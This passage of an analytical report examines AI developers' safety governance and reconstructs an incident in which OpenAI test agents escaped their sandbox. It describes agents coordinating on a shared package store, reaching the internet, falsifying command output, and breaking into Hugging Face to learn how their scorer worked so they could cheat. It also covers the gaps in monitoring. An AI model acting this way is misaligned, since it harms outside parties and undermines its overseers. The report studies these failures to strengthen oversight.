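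The newer framework also mentions two incident response plans, one for AI safety and one for cybersecurity. The safety plan has procedures for judging severity and notifying the right teams, and response teams can contain an incident. An agent that leaves its sandbox and attacks another company could fall under both plans. If the plans put different people in charge, responders could spend the first hour working out who should lead. The public summary does not explain how OpenAI would resolve this, though the plans themselves may.

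OpenAI has since extended its reviews to earlier stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training. The company also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The April 2025 rules may therefore not fully describe how the company makes decisions now.

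OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the change most clearly. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A model therefore needs a review before even OpenAI's own employees can use it for practical work. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so the SAG's involvement still looks optional.

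A review between stages does not determine who can interrupt a run during a stage, and July's agents were in the research stage throughout. OpenAI's new escalation rules cover such interruptions. Before those rules existed, the decision could fall to people well below the SAG or the chief executive. On 27 June, after an alert about agents probing the research network, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

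### Stuckey, Brockman and Altman

OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) is Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026. The company's published frameworks give the CISO little formal power over models. The decision rules in the Preparedness Framework do not mention the role. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the CISO may propose changes to the document, as may the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the general counsel and several others, and the legal department runs the revision process.

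The CISO may still have considerable power in practice. Much of a security team's authority lies in being able to do things like disconnect a server or revoke a password, and companies rarely publish rules on who may do so. OpenAI states that access to the weights of unreleased models requires approval from more than one party, and the security team is very likely one of them at least sometimes.

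In September 2026, unnamed employees told The New York Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was "not closely involved", according to the article's text in DT Next. The article gives no examples of these decisions and does not specify how the two men divide them. It records no denial by OpenAI, but its sources are unnamed, and some may have been in dispute with the executives they were describing.

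If the account is right, security at OpenAI has the attention of someone with real power. Brockman can presumably give orders to both researchers and security staff. Equifax's security team suffered from having no such person above it. A CISO who works directly with the president should get answers quickly.

But Brockman also has commercial goals. In August 2026, one unnamed source told Axios that he was becoming more involved at every level of the company and building a leadership team that he hopes will take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026)). A president responsible for both security and commercial goals can settle a conflict between a security measure and a deadline in one conversation, but he can also choose the deadline without anyone outside that conversation knowing there was a conflict.

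In an organisation chart from The Information, Brockman reports to Altman. The chart seems to describe an earlier period, since it has Brockman spending most of his time writing code. If the reporting line is unchanged, a CISO who disagreed with Brockman would have to appeal to Altman, the chief executive, who reportedly follows security from a distance. Altman would know less about the dispute than either of them, and might well defer to Brockman, his president.

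Two other OpenAI executives have related responsibilities. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, recently took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Safety staff now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. An alert about an agent could concern Stuckey, Sottiaux and Glaese at once, so it would help to know who decides if they disagree.

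### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff sent reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee whose job is to make sure the policy works. These two decided whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors.

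Relevant decisions on training and deployment required the responsible scaling officer's approval. This gave the officer more authority than the SAG has, because OpenAI's chief executive can proceed without hearing from the SAG or over its objection. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about any breach of the policy that posed a material risk. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer's own conduct to a director.

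The post is not independent of research, though. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took it over in October 2024. He has the standing to refuse a release, which a more junior official might lack, but he also has obvious reasons to want the research to go quickly. Brockman's position at OpenAI has the same advantage and drawback.

The Trust had a modest role in individual decisions. Version 2.2 of the policy required the company to inform the Trust of a decision to proceed and to consult it on policy changes, but neither needed the Trust's approval. The Trust's influence comes mainly from choosing directors, which takes effect over years and so does not help someone with an urgent warning.

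Anthropic's CISO had no part in these approvals, although security standards made up a large part of the policy. The CISO's team had to protect the model weights to the required standard, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer judged whether the protection was good enough. The security team could therefore influence a release by reporting that it had not met the standard, and it would have much more influence if the standard was specific than if it was vague.

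Version 3 replaced this policy in February 2026 and reorganised it around regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. The division of powers described here comes from version 2.2, and some details may have changed since.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other four developers published frameworks in 2025 that generally assign decisions to groups or to executives of a certain rank. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to judge the argument for a model's safety adequate before general release, and names the company's AGI Safety Council as one of the bodies that may review its response to a dangerous capability. In September 2025, the company extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This covered more of a model's internal use than most release policies do, but it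 still did not cover test runs.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from other specialists if needed, and a leadership team approves the release or asks for more work. Meta also promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's highest risk level. Microsoft's framework, which has the same title as OpenAI's newer one, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 was less specific. The company said it intended to assign "risk owners" to particular risks and that it might shut down a system in an emergency.

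The table compares these arrangements. A dash marks a question this report leaves open, though the developer may have published an answer. Some of the 2025 arrangements may have changed, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026.

| Developer and document | Who recommends | Who decides on a release | Who can stop a run | Who can appeal to the board |
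|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and later rules | SAG | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision and the SSC can halt a release | Staff paged for the most severe alerts, under rules announced after July 2026 | No right of appeal in the decision rules; the SSC can demand reports |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The same two decide whether training proceeds; for a test under way: — | Responsible scaling officer; staff, if the complaint is about that officer |
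| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | — | A corporate governance body | — | — |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Development stops at the highest risk level; on whose order: — | — |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | — | — | Emergency shutdown is possible; on whose order: — | — |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | — | — |

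The column on releases is the fullest, partly because regulators and customers ask about releases and partly because a release is a single event that a company can plan for. A run that goes wrong, by contrast, may need a decision within minutes from somebody whose name would never appear in a public framework. A developer could reasonably keep those names private but still publish which position has the authority to decide.

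### What a framework's score measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave their reasons and suggested an improvement.

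Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest for risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks it. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best of its peers would reach 75%. This is fairly hopeful, because AI developers have already written down most of what the researchers were looking for. Governance also requires no scientific breakthrough, unlike estimating the probability that a model will cause a disaster.

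Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive dedicated to risk, presumably because of its responsible scaling officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it properly. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. The researchers could not tell from most companies' frameworks who made the final decision or had a veto.

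OpenAI's decision rules are unusually clear on that last point, but they show that clear rules don't ensure independence. A framework can state clearly that the chief executive makes every decision. Whether that works well depends on how far chief executives can be trusted to act on warnings that cost them money. The twelve-company study's criteria give credit for officers and auditors who can challenge the decision. Those criteria come from a risk-management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the study's researchers, had proposed with others earlier in 2025. Readers who doubt that the methods of nuclear power suit AI developers will put less weight on the study's totals, although its findings on individual roles remain useful.

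Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of their study, which scored documents rather than practice. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not assess its quality, and a company may not do what it has written. Conversely, a change such as Microsoft's appointment of deputy CISOs may protect models but earn no point if the framework leaves it out. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise less than it does.

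OpenAI's sandboxes show how far practice can differ from written security policy. The Preparedness Framework commits the company to testing and documenting changes to its systems for models with High capability, and to having more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure. But three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, and that employees often modified these tools for their own work. These changes were not always checked for security problems, they said. OpenAI said that it now conducts regular reviews. The sandboxes may not have counted as critical infrastructure at the time, in which case nobody broke the approval rule, but the employees who changed them were still making security decisions.

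## What happened to the early warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Three times before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw signs of the behaviour that led to it. In late May 2026, a team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call responders traced an alert to a running evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, incident responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

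Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, in which the company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post of the same day has nearly the same sentence, but with "should have". With that wording OpenAI comes close to admitting a mistake, whereas "could have" concedes only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI was also franker about causes in the blog post, acknowledging that weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated early signs contributed to the incident. In the press, Metz and Stone quoted the "could have" version in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* paraphrased the "should have" version.

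### The signals in order

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package store that could fetch packages from outside. Agents in supposedly separate sandboxes all used the same copy of Artifactory, so they could leave notes for one another there.

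They had started doing so in training. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a request for it in Artifactory. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI worked out much of this afterwards.

The table, based on OpenAI's technical report, lists what people noticed at the time and what they decided. The last column gives times relative to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production server.

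| Date | Signal, and who saw it | Decision | What followed | Time from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | Not disclosed | The agents' messages and internet access continued | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network; on-call responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Agents kept administrator access to Artifactory for eight more days | 14 days before |
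| 5 July | Artifactory had failed late on 4 July; incident responders found an administrator-level compromise | Take Artifactory offline, revoke credentials, rebuild | The rebuild cleared the message board | 5 days before |
| 7 July | No new signal reported | Resume cyber evaluations | Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July | 4 days before |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | ExploitGym runs continued | 5–6 days after |
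| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Investigate, then stop the ExploitGym runs | Responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contact Hugging Face, block ExploitGym entirely | OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July | 9 days after |

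Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had about six and a half weeks to respond after the first sighting, two weeks after the first security alert, and just over five days after it discovered the compromise of Artifactory.

According to OpenAI's dates, all three security alerts came on a weekend: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (the day after a US public holiday) and Sunday 19 July. This may be a coincidence, and OpenAI's report does not discuss staffing. But the timing affects how easily a responder could have found someone senior to consult.

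OpenAI may have missed other signals. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, told Reuters that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to probe the network, but found no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the activity in May could have prevented the July attack, but no decision right would have helped anyone detect it.

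### Late May: what became of the team's sighting?

OpenAI said in its statement that one team knew in late May that the company's models were using a flaw to reach the internet. Metz and Stone fairly summarised this as OpenAI knowing. The company has not disclosed which team knew, what that team thought of the behaviour, or whether it told the security team.

The team may not have grasped the danger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. If staff already knew this in May, another board might have seemed normal, as damaged seals came to seem to the engineers in Vaughan's account of Challenger. But the researchers told METR this after the break-in, and they may have learned of the earlier boards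 only by looking back. Unauthorised internet access is also harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had deliberately blocked it.

No public evidence shows that the team wanted to stop a run but lacked the power to do so. Slightly more evidence points to pressure from executives. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) criticised the company for racing ahead after two employees had e-mailed executives about poor monitoring. It is unclear whether either employee had anything to do with the May sighting, so the executives' reply about release dates shows their attitude to such concerns but doesn't explain what happened to the warning about that sighting.

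The May sighting was probably the most valuable of the three warnings, because the models were still being trained. OpenAI says the agents behind the July attack had trained while the message board and internet access were available. It found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the main model. Some training tasks had also rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment.

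The agents may have acquired a habit that security staff could not remove by revoking a password, as they could to shut out an ordinary intruder. After OpenAI wiped the message board in July, its agents built another within three days, using a different method. An earlier response might therefore have changed the model as well as its surroundings, although OpenAI has not tested how the model would have behaved had it trained without the board.

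### 27 June: on-call staff advise against stopping

At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool detected a port sweep, a check of many network entry points to see which are open. The responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, so they knew about two of the main methods used in the later attack.

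OpenAI has not explained why they still thought the run could continue. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a port sweep that would be alarming from an outside intruder might have looked normal. Once they traced the alert to a known test, they may have felt the problem was solved, even though the test itself was causing it.

The responders also seem to have missed the agents' administrator access. OpenAI writes that in the 5 July investigation, responders "this time" found evidence of an unauthorised user account and other signs of compromise. Agents had created accounts with administrator powers on the evening of 26 June, so the evidence was very likely already there when the alert came. Checking who held administrator rights in Artifactory might have revealed it. The responders would have needed time and access to the right records, but probably not a more senior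 position.

OpenAI has not disclosed who could have stopped the run that day. The on-call staff may have had the authority to stop it and chosen not to, or they may only have been able to advise whoever owned the evaluation. But they advised against stopping, so more authority would have changed the outcome only if lacking it had influenced their advice. It may have, since people who expect a refusal sometimes don't ask. But in the MERIT trial, hospital staff usually didn't call an emergency team when they could have, even though they needed nobody's permission.

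A failure to recognise the danger explains the missed warning on 27 June better than the other two explanations. The failure was only partial, because the responders saw much of what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. There is no evidence that a deadline influenced them, but OpenAI has published too little about the decision to rule that out.

### 5 July: a repaired server and a missing piece of knowledge

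OpenAI's security staff were able to act by 5 July, so a lack of power does not explain the response to this warning. They took down a service that research depended on, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version of the service online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the time OpenAI records for opening the incident. METR reports that OpenAI also paused some evaluations over the next few days.

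The response focused much more on the compromised server than on the agents that had compromised it. Staff closed the route to administrator access and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so a copy of the messages probably survived, but the company does not report that anyone read them at the time.

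According to OpenAI's technical report, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But on-call responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days earlier. Either they did not tell the leaders, or they described it in a way that made it sound unimportant. OpenAI's admission that weak escalation contributed to the incident is consistent with both.

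Sabin (2026) wrote in the Axios article *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Both descriptions seem to apply, but to different people. The responders on duty in June knew about the message board and did not think it warranted stopping the run. The leaders in July had more power to act, but did not know about the board or understand its importance. None of the three explanations quite covers a case in which one group had the knowledge and another had the power.

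A searchable record of earlier alerts might have shown the July leaders what the June responders had found, if it had linked both events to ExploitGym and Artifactory. A rule requiring responders to report any unauthorised communication between agents to a safety researcher, whatever they thought of it, might also have helped the leaders learn of the findings. Having more authority would not have given the leaders this information.

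### 7 July: permission to restart

The security team's authority might have mattered more in the separate decision to restart the evaluations, because someone had to judge whether it was safe to resume and the tests could wait for that judgement. METR reports that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but neither organisation has said who approved it or whether the security team could have refused.

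A security leader with the right to refuse the restart could have asked why the agents had attacked Artifactory. But a leader who did not know about the message board might well have approved it, because staff had closed the known vulnerability, revoked the credentials and replaced the server. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, the new server had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Anyone who saw this could have concluded that the repair worked, or that agents were still trying to get out.

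The tests then resumed. METR describes experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The earliest of those it studied started at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later and less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

The test itself deserved a second look, because many of its tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to cheat. This had already happened on 8 May, when an agent that could not reach the files it needed tried to compromise Artifactory. During the July incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed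 on the message board were among the 198 unsolved.

A safety researcher might have recognised this pattern more easily than a security engineer, and could have recommended removing the worst tasks before the restart. It is unknown whether one took part in the decision.

It is also unclear whether pressure to ship caused the quick restart. OpenAI runs these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so delaying them could hold up a product. The executives' reported reply to the e-mails also makes it plausible that schedules influenced the decision. But staff who believed they had fixed the problem would have had little reason to wait even without a schedule.

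### What METR and Redwood Research found

After the incident, OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

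Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. OpenAI reports no alert about this, and nobody there seems to have noticed it until the investigation that began on 19 July.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tests, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

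Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. Someone reading those passages would have needed little expertise to see that something was wrong. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI could have recognised the danger if a person or a suitable automated monitor had been reading the agents' reasoning.

At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI's timeline lists no intervention by responders that night, so the shutdown may have been accidental. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, about two days after the agents first extracted data from its production systems and six days before OpenAI's own alert.

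METR and Redwood's findings reveal much less about OpenAI's staff. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the two organisations to events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gave the same dates. METR's full report gives 26 June as the start of the agreed period, but adds that nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt.

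The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. METR and Redwood therefore did not assess the advice of 27 June, the response on 5 July or the approval on 7 July, although all three fell within the longer period.

Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned the independence of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objecting to its narrow scope and to OpenAI's right to redact non-public information. One argued that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. METR acknowledged that it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators, but stood by its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI twice invited the team back to examine more data.

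The team also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. METR warned that the model may have made errors and that its readings were often biased in favour of the agents. The broad account of the agents' behaviour is still fairly convincing, because the investigators could compare the messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They had no comparable records of what OpenAI's staff knew.

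### 19 July: the same test, a different decision

OpenAI's first clue after the breach came on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. This was normal, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to suspect its own agents if its leaders believed that the rebuilt server had contained them. If they had known about the message board and the internet access in May, they might have asked whether OpenAI's agents were responsible.

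At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers. The response was probably quick by the standards of most corporate investigations, but it was slow compared with the agents.

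The alerts on 27 June and in July both led to the same test. On-call staff advised in June that the run could continue, but responders stopped it in July. OpenAI has not reported any change in their powers between the two dates, and it announced its new rules on stopping runs only in August. The evidence and people's expectations more probably explain the different decisions. The July investigation found stolen credentials and administrator accounts that agents had created, two weeks after the previous compromise of Artifactory.

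This suggests that someone had the authority to stop the run on 27 June too, although a senior manager may have given the order in July. It also suggests that experience had made the responders more ready to act. Hugging Face suffered some of the harm that came with gaining that experience.

### Would today's monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 UTC on 10 July. By then, agents had been able to reach the internet for more than two days and had been using a new message board for about 36 hours. The claim is less ambitious than it may sound, because a good monitor could have raised the alarm much earlier. OpenAI's wording does allow for an earlier page.

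Monitoring would probably have helped. The earlier system did not cover these evaluations, so even a mediocre monitor would have been an improvement. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that at least 7% of the agents it studied had falsified some of the recorded output of their commands, but the agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning, which the monitor reads.

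But OpenAI improved the monitor with the benefit of hindsight, and has not published how many false alarms the new version would have raised. In a test with many impossible tasks, a lot of agents will try to cheat, usually in harmless ways such as looking for answers on public websites. If the monitor had paged people about every attempt, they might have stopped paying attention before 10 July. OpenAI reserves pages for the most severe alerts, but it is difficult for the monitor to identify those reliably.

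METR did not check the claim because safeguards were outside its agreement. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is some cause for concern, because a monitor as sympathetic to other agents as Sol was could explain away suspicious behaviour. OpenAI could make the claim much easier to assess by running the same monitor on its May and June records and a sample of ordinary tests, then publishing how often it would have paged someone.

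Even a perfect alert would only have prompted responders to decide whether to stop the run. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, they investigated a real alert and advised letting the run continue. An alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if they had reached a different conclusion. They probably would have under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, which favours stopping when responders are unsure. The value of the day's warning therefore depends on the new decision rule as much as on the new monitor.

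### A failure of sandbox design?

Some security specialists think the important mistake came before any of these warnings. Security engineer Horatau (2026) called the incident a major failure of security operations in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI had separated its agents from one another but connected them all to a shared service with network access. Horatau pointed out that designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes assume an attacker will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

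OpenAI has in effect replied that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. This reasonably defends the individual barriers, but it does not answer Horatau's point, because a second barrier is meant to stop attackers who have found an unknown flaw in the first. OpenAI seems to have accepted this principle, as it has removed Artifactory from this research environment and is adding independent layers of network isolation, so that a single failure should no longer be enough for agents to escape.

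If Horatau is right, requiring a security team to approve the sandbox's design might have prevented the incident. The team could have objected to the shared service before anyone ran ExploitGym, without having to interpret an ambiguous alert at a weekend. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of such tools. But the team would still have had to foresee that agents would use a package store to communicate with one another, and OpenAI's security staff may have been no better at predicting this than its researchers.

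### Three facts that could change the assessment

When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee its review. The committee may therefore know more about the decisions than the public does. In August, OpenAI was still examining the processes that had shaped its response.

OpenAI's phrase "an internal team" leaves unclear whether the team that saw the agents' behaviour in May reported it to the security team, or was itself the security team. An unanswered report would point to a problem with priorities or workload, while a sighting that never left the research group would point to poor communication between researchers and the security team.

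It would also help to know who could have stopped the run on 27 June, and whether the on-call staff knew who that was. If they believed the decision belonged to the researchers who owned the test, their advice might reflect their view of their role more than their judgment of the danger. Clear authority to stop a run would then look much more useful than the present evidence suggests.

OpenAI could disclose who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew. If the security team asked for more time and someone overruled it, this was a conflict over authority. If the team itself approved the restart, it already had the power that many critics want to give it, and it used that power to let the tests resume.

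## What happens when staff who cannot decide warn the leaders who can?

OpenAI employees who could not make security decisions repeatedly warned people who could, in e-mails, memos and conversations with directors. The warnings began before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Outsiders and OpenAI's own agents later got through some of the security gaps that staff had described. Some of the employees who gave warnings concluded that leaders cared more about speed than security, while OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Four people who had raised concerns later lost their jobs, and OpenAI denies that the concerns were the reason.

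### The e-mails about monitoring

The New York Times story of 29 September 2026, which Business Standard republished, describes the best-documented case. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI then added no further protections.

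The evidence for these claims is uneven. The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised the concern, so there is little doubt that the employees put it in writing. It is less clear whether the reporters also read the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees. Only the employees say that nothing changed afterwards, and the Times did not name them because they had no permission to speak. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times printed with the story.

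If the employees described the executives' answer correctly, it addressed the schedule, not the risk. The executives could have replied that the existing monitoring was good enough, or that the sandbox made more of it unnecessary. Either reply would have been a checkable judgement about the danger, and a formal risk acceptance would have recorded it.

The employees were right that monitoring was the weak point, because OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests from which the agents escaped. On 29 October, OpenAI reported that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI built those monitors with hindsight, but the result still makes it hard to argue that better monitoring was not worth a delay.

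Twenty House Democrats raised the e-mails in a letter to Altman dated the same day. They wrote that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter did not mention the employees' warnings.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is a more serious accusation than missing one, and an email to an executive could help show which happened. Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has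 identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Complaints since before ChatGPT

The two e-mails followed years of similar complaints, which five people familiar with the matter described to Reuters (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management was more interested in keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic.

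They complained mainly that individual employees could read too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones they did not work on. Staff also kept much of their research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository was so dense and disorganized that it may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now sift through that much material, according to the Reuters article on NDTV.

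OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The two sides seem to agree that access was once wider, but disagree about how much an intruder could have learned from that access. OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information by mid-2025, so its leaders did not entirely ignore these complaints.

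Few people have criticised OpenAI's priorities under their own names. One is Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026 and later posted that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. He was writing about AI leaders in general, so his post supports the employees' view of the incentives but doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI overruled a particular warning.

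In July 2026 the security company Hacktron AI showed that the worry about the code was realistic. It said three of its researchers had used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

Three of Reuters' sources also described the unreviewed sandbox changes mentioned earlier. They feared that outsiders could attack the modified tools, whereas the July attack came from agents inside. It is unclear whether anyone raised this concern with OpenAI's leaders before the attack.

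OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". According to one source, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. It announced its "next internal security sprint" after Reuters asked for comment. Both steps came soon after outside pressure, though OpenAI may have planned them earlier.

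Other developers have had security failures too. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential AI information on behalf of China, and in late October a start-up said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached staff discussions on Slack. Much less of these companies' internal correspondence has reached the press, so it is unclear whether their employees had given similar warnings.

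### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he shared the memo with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The hacker could have found the details there if staff discussed GPT-4 in those channels, and other employees had complained about that kind of exposure.

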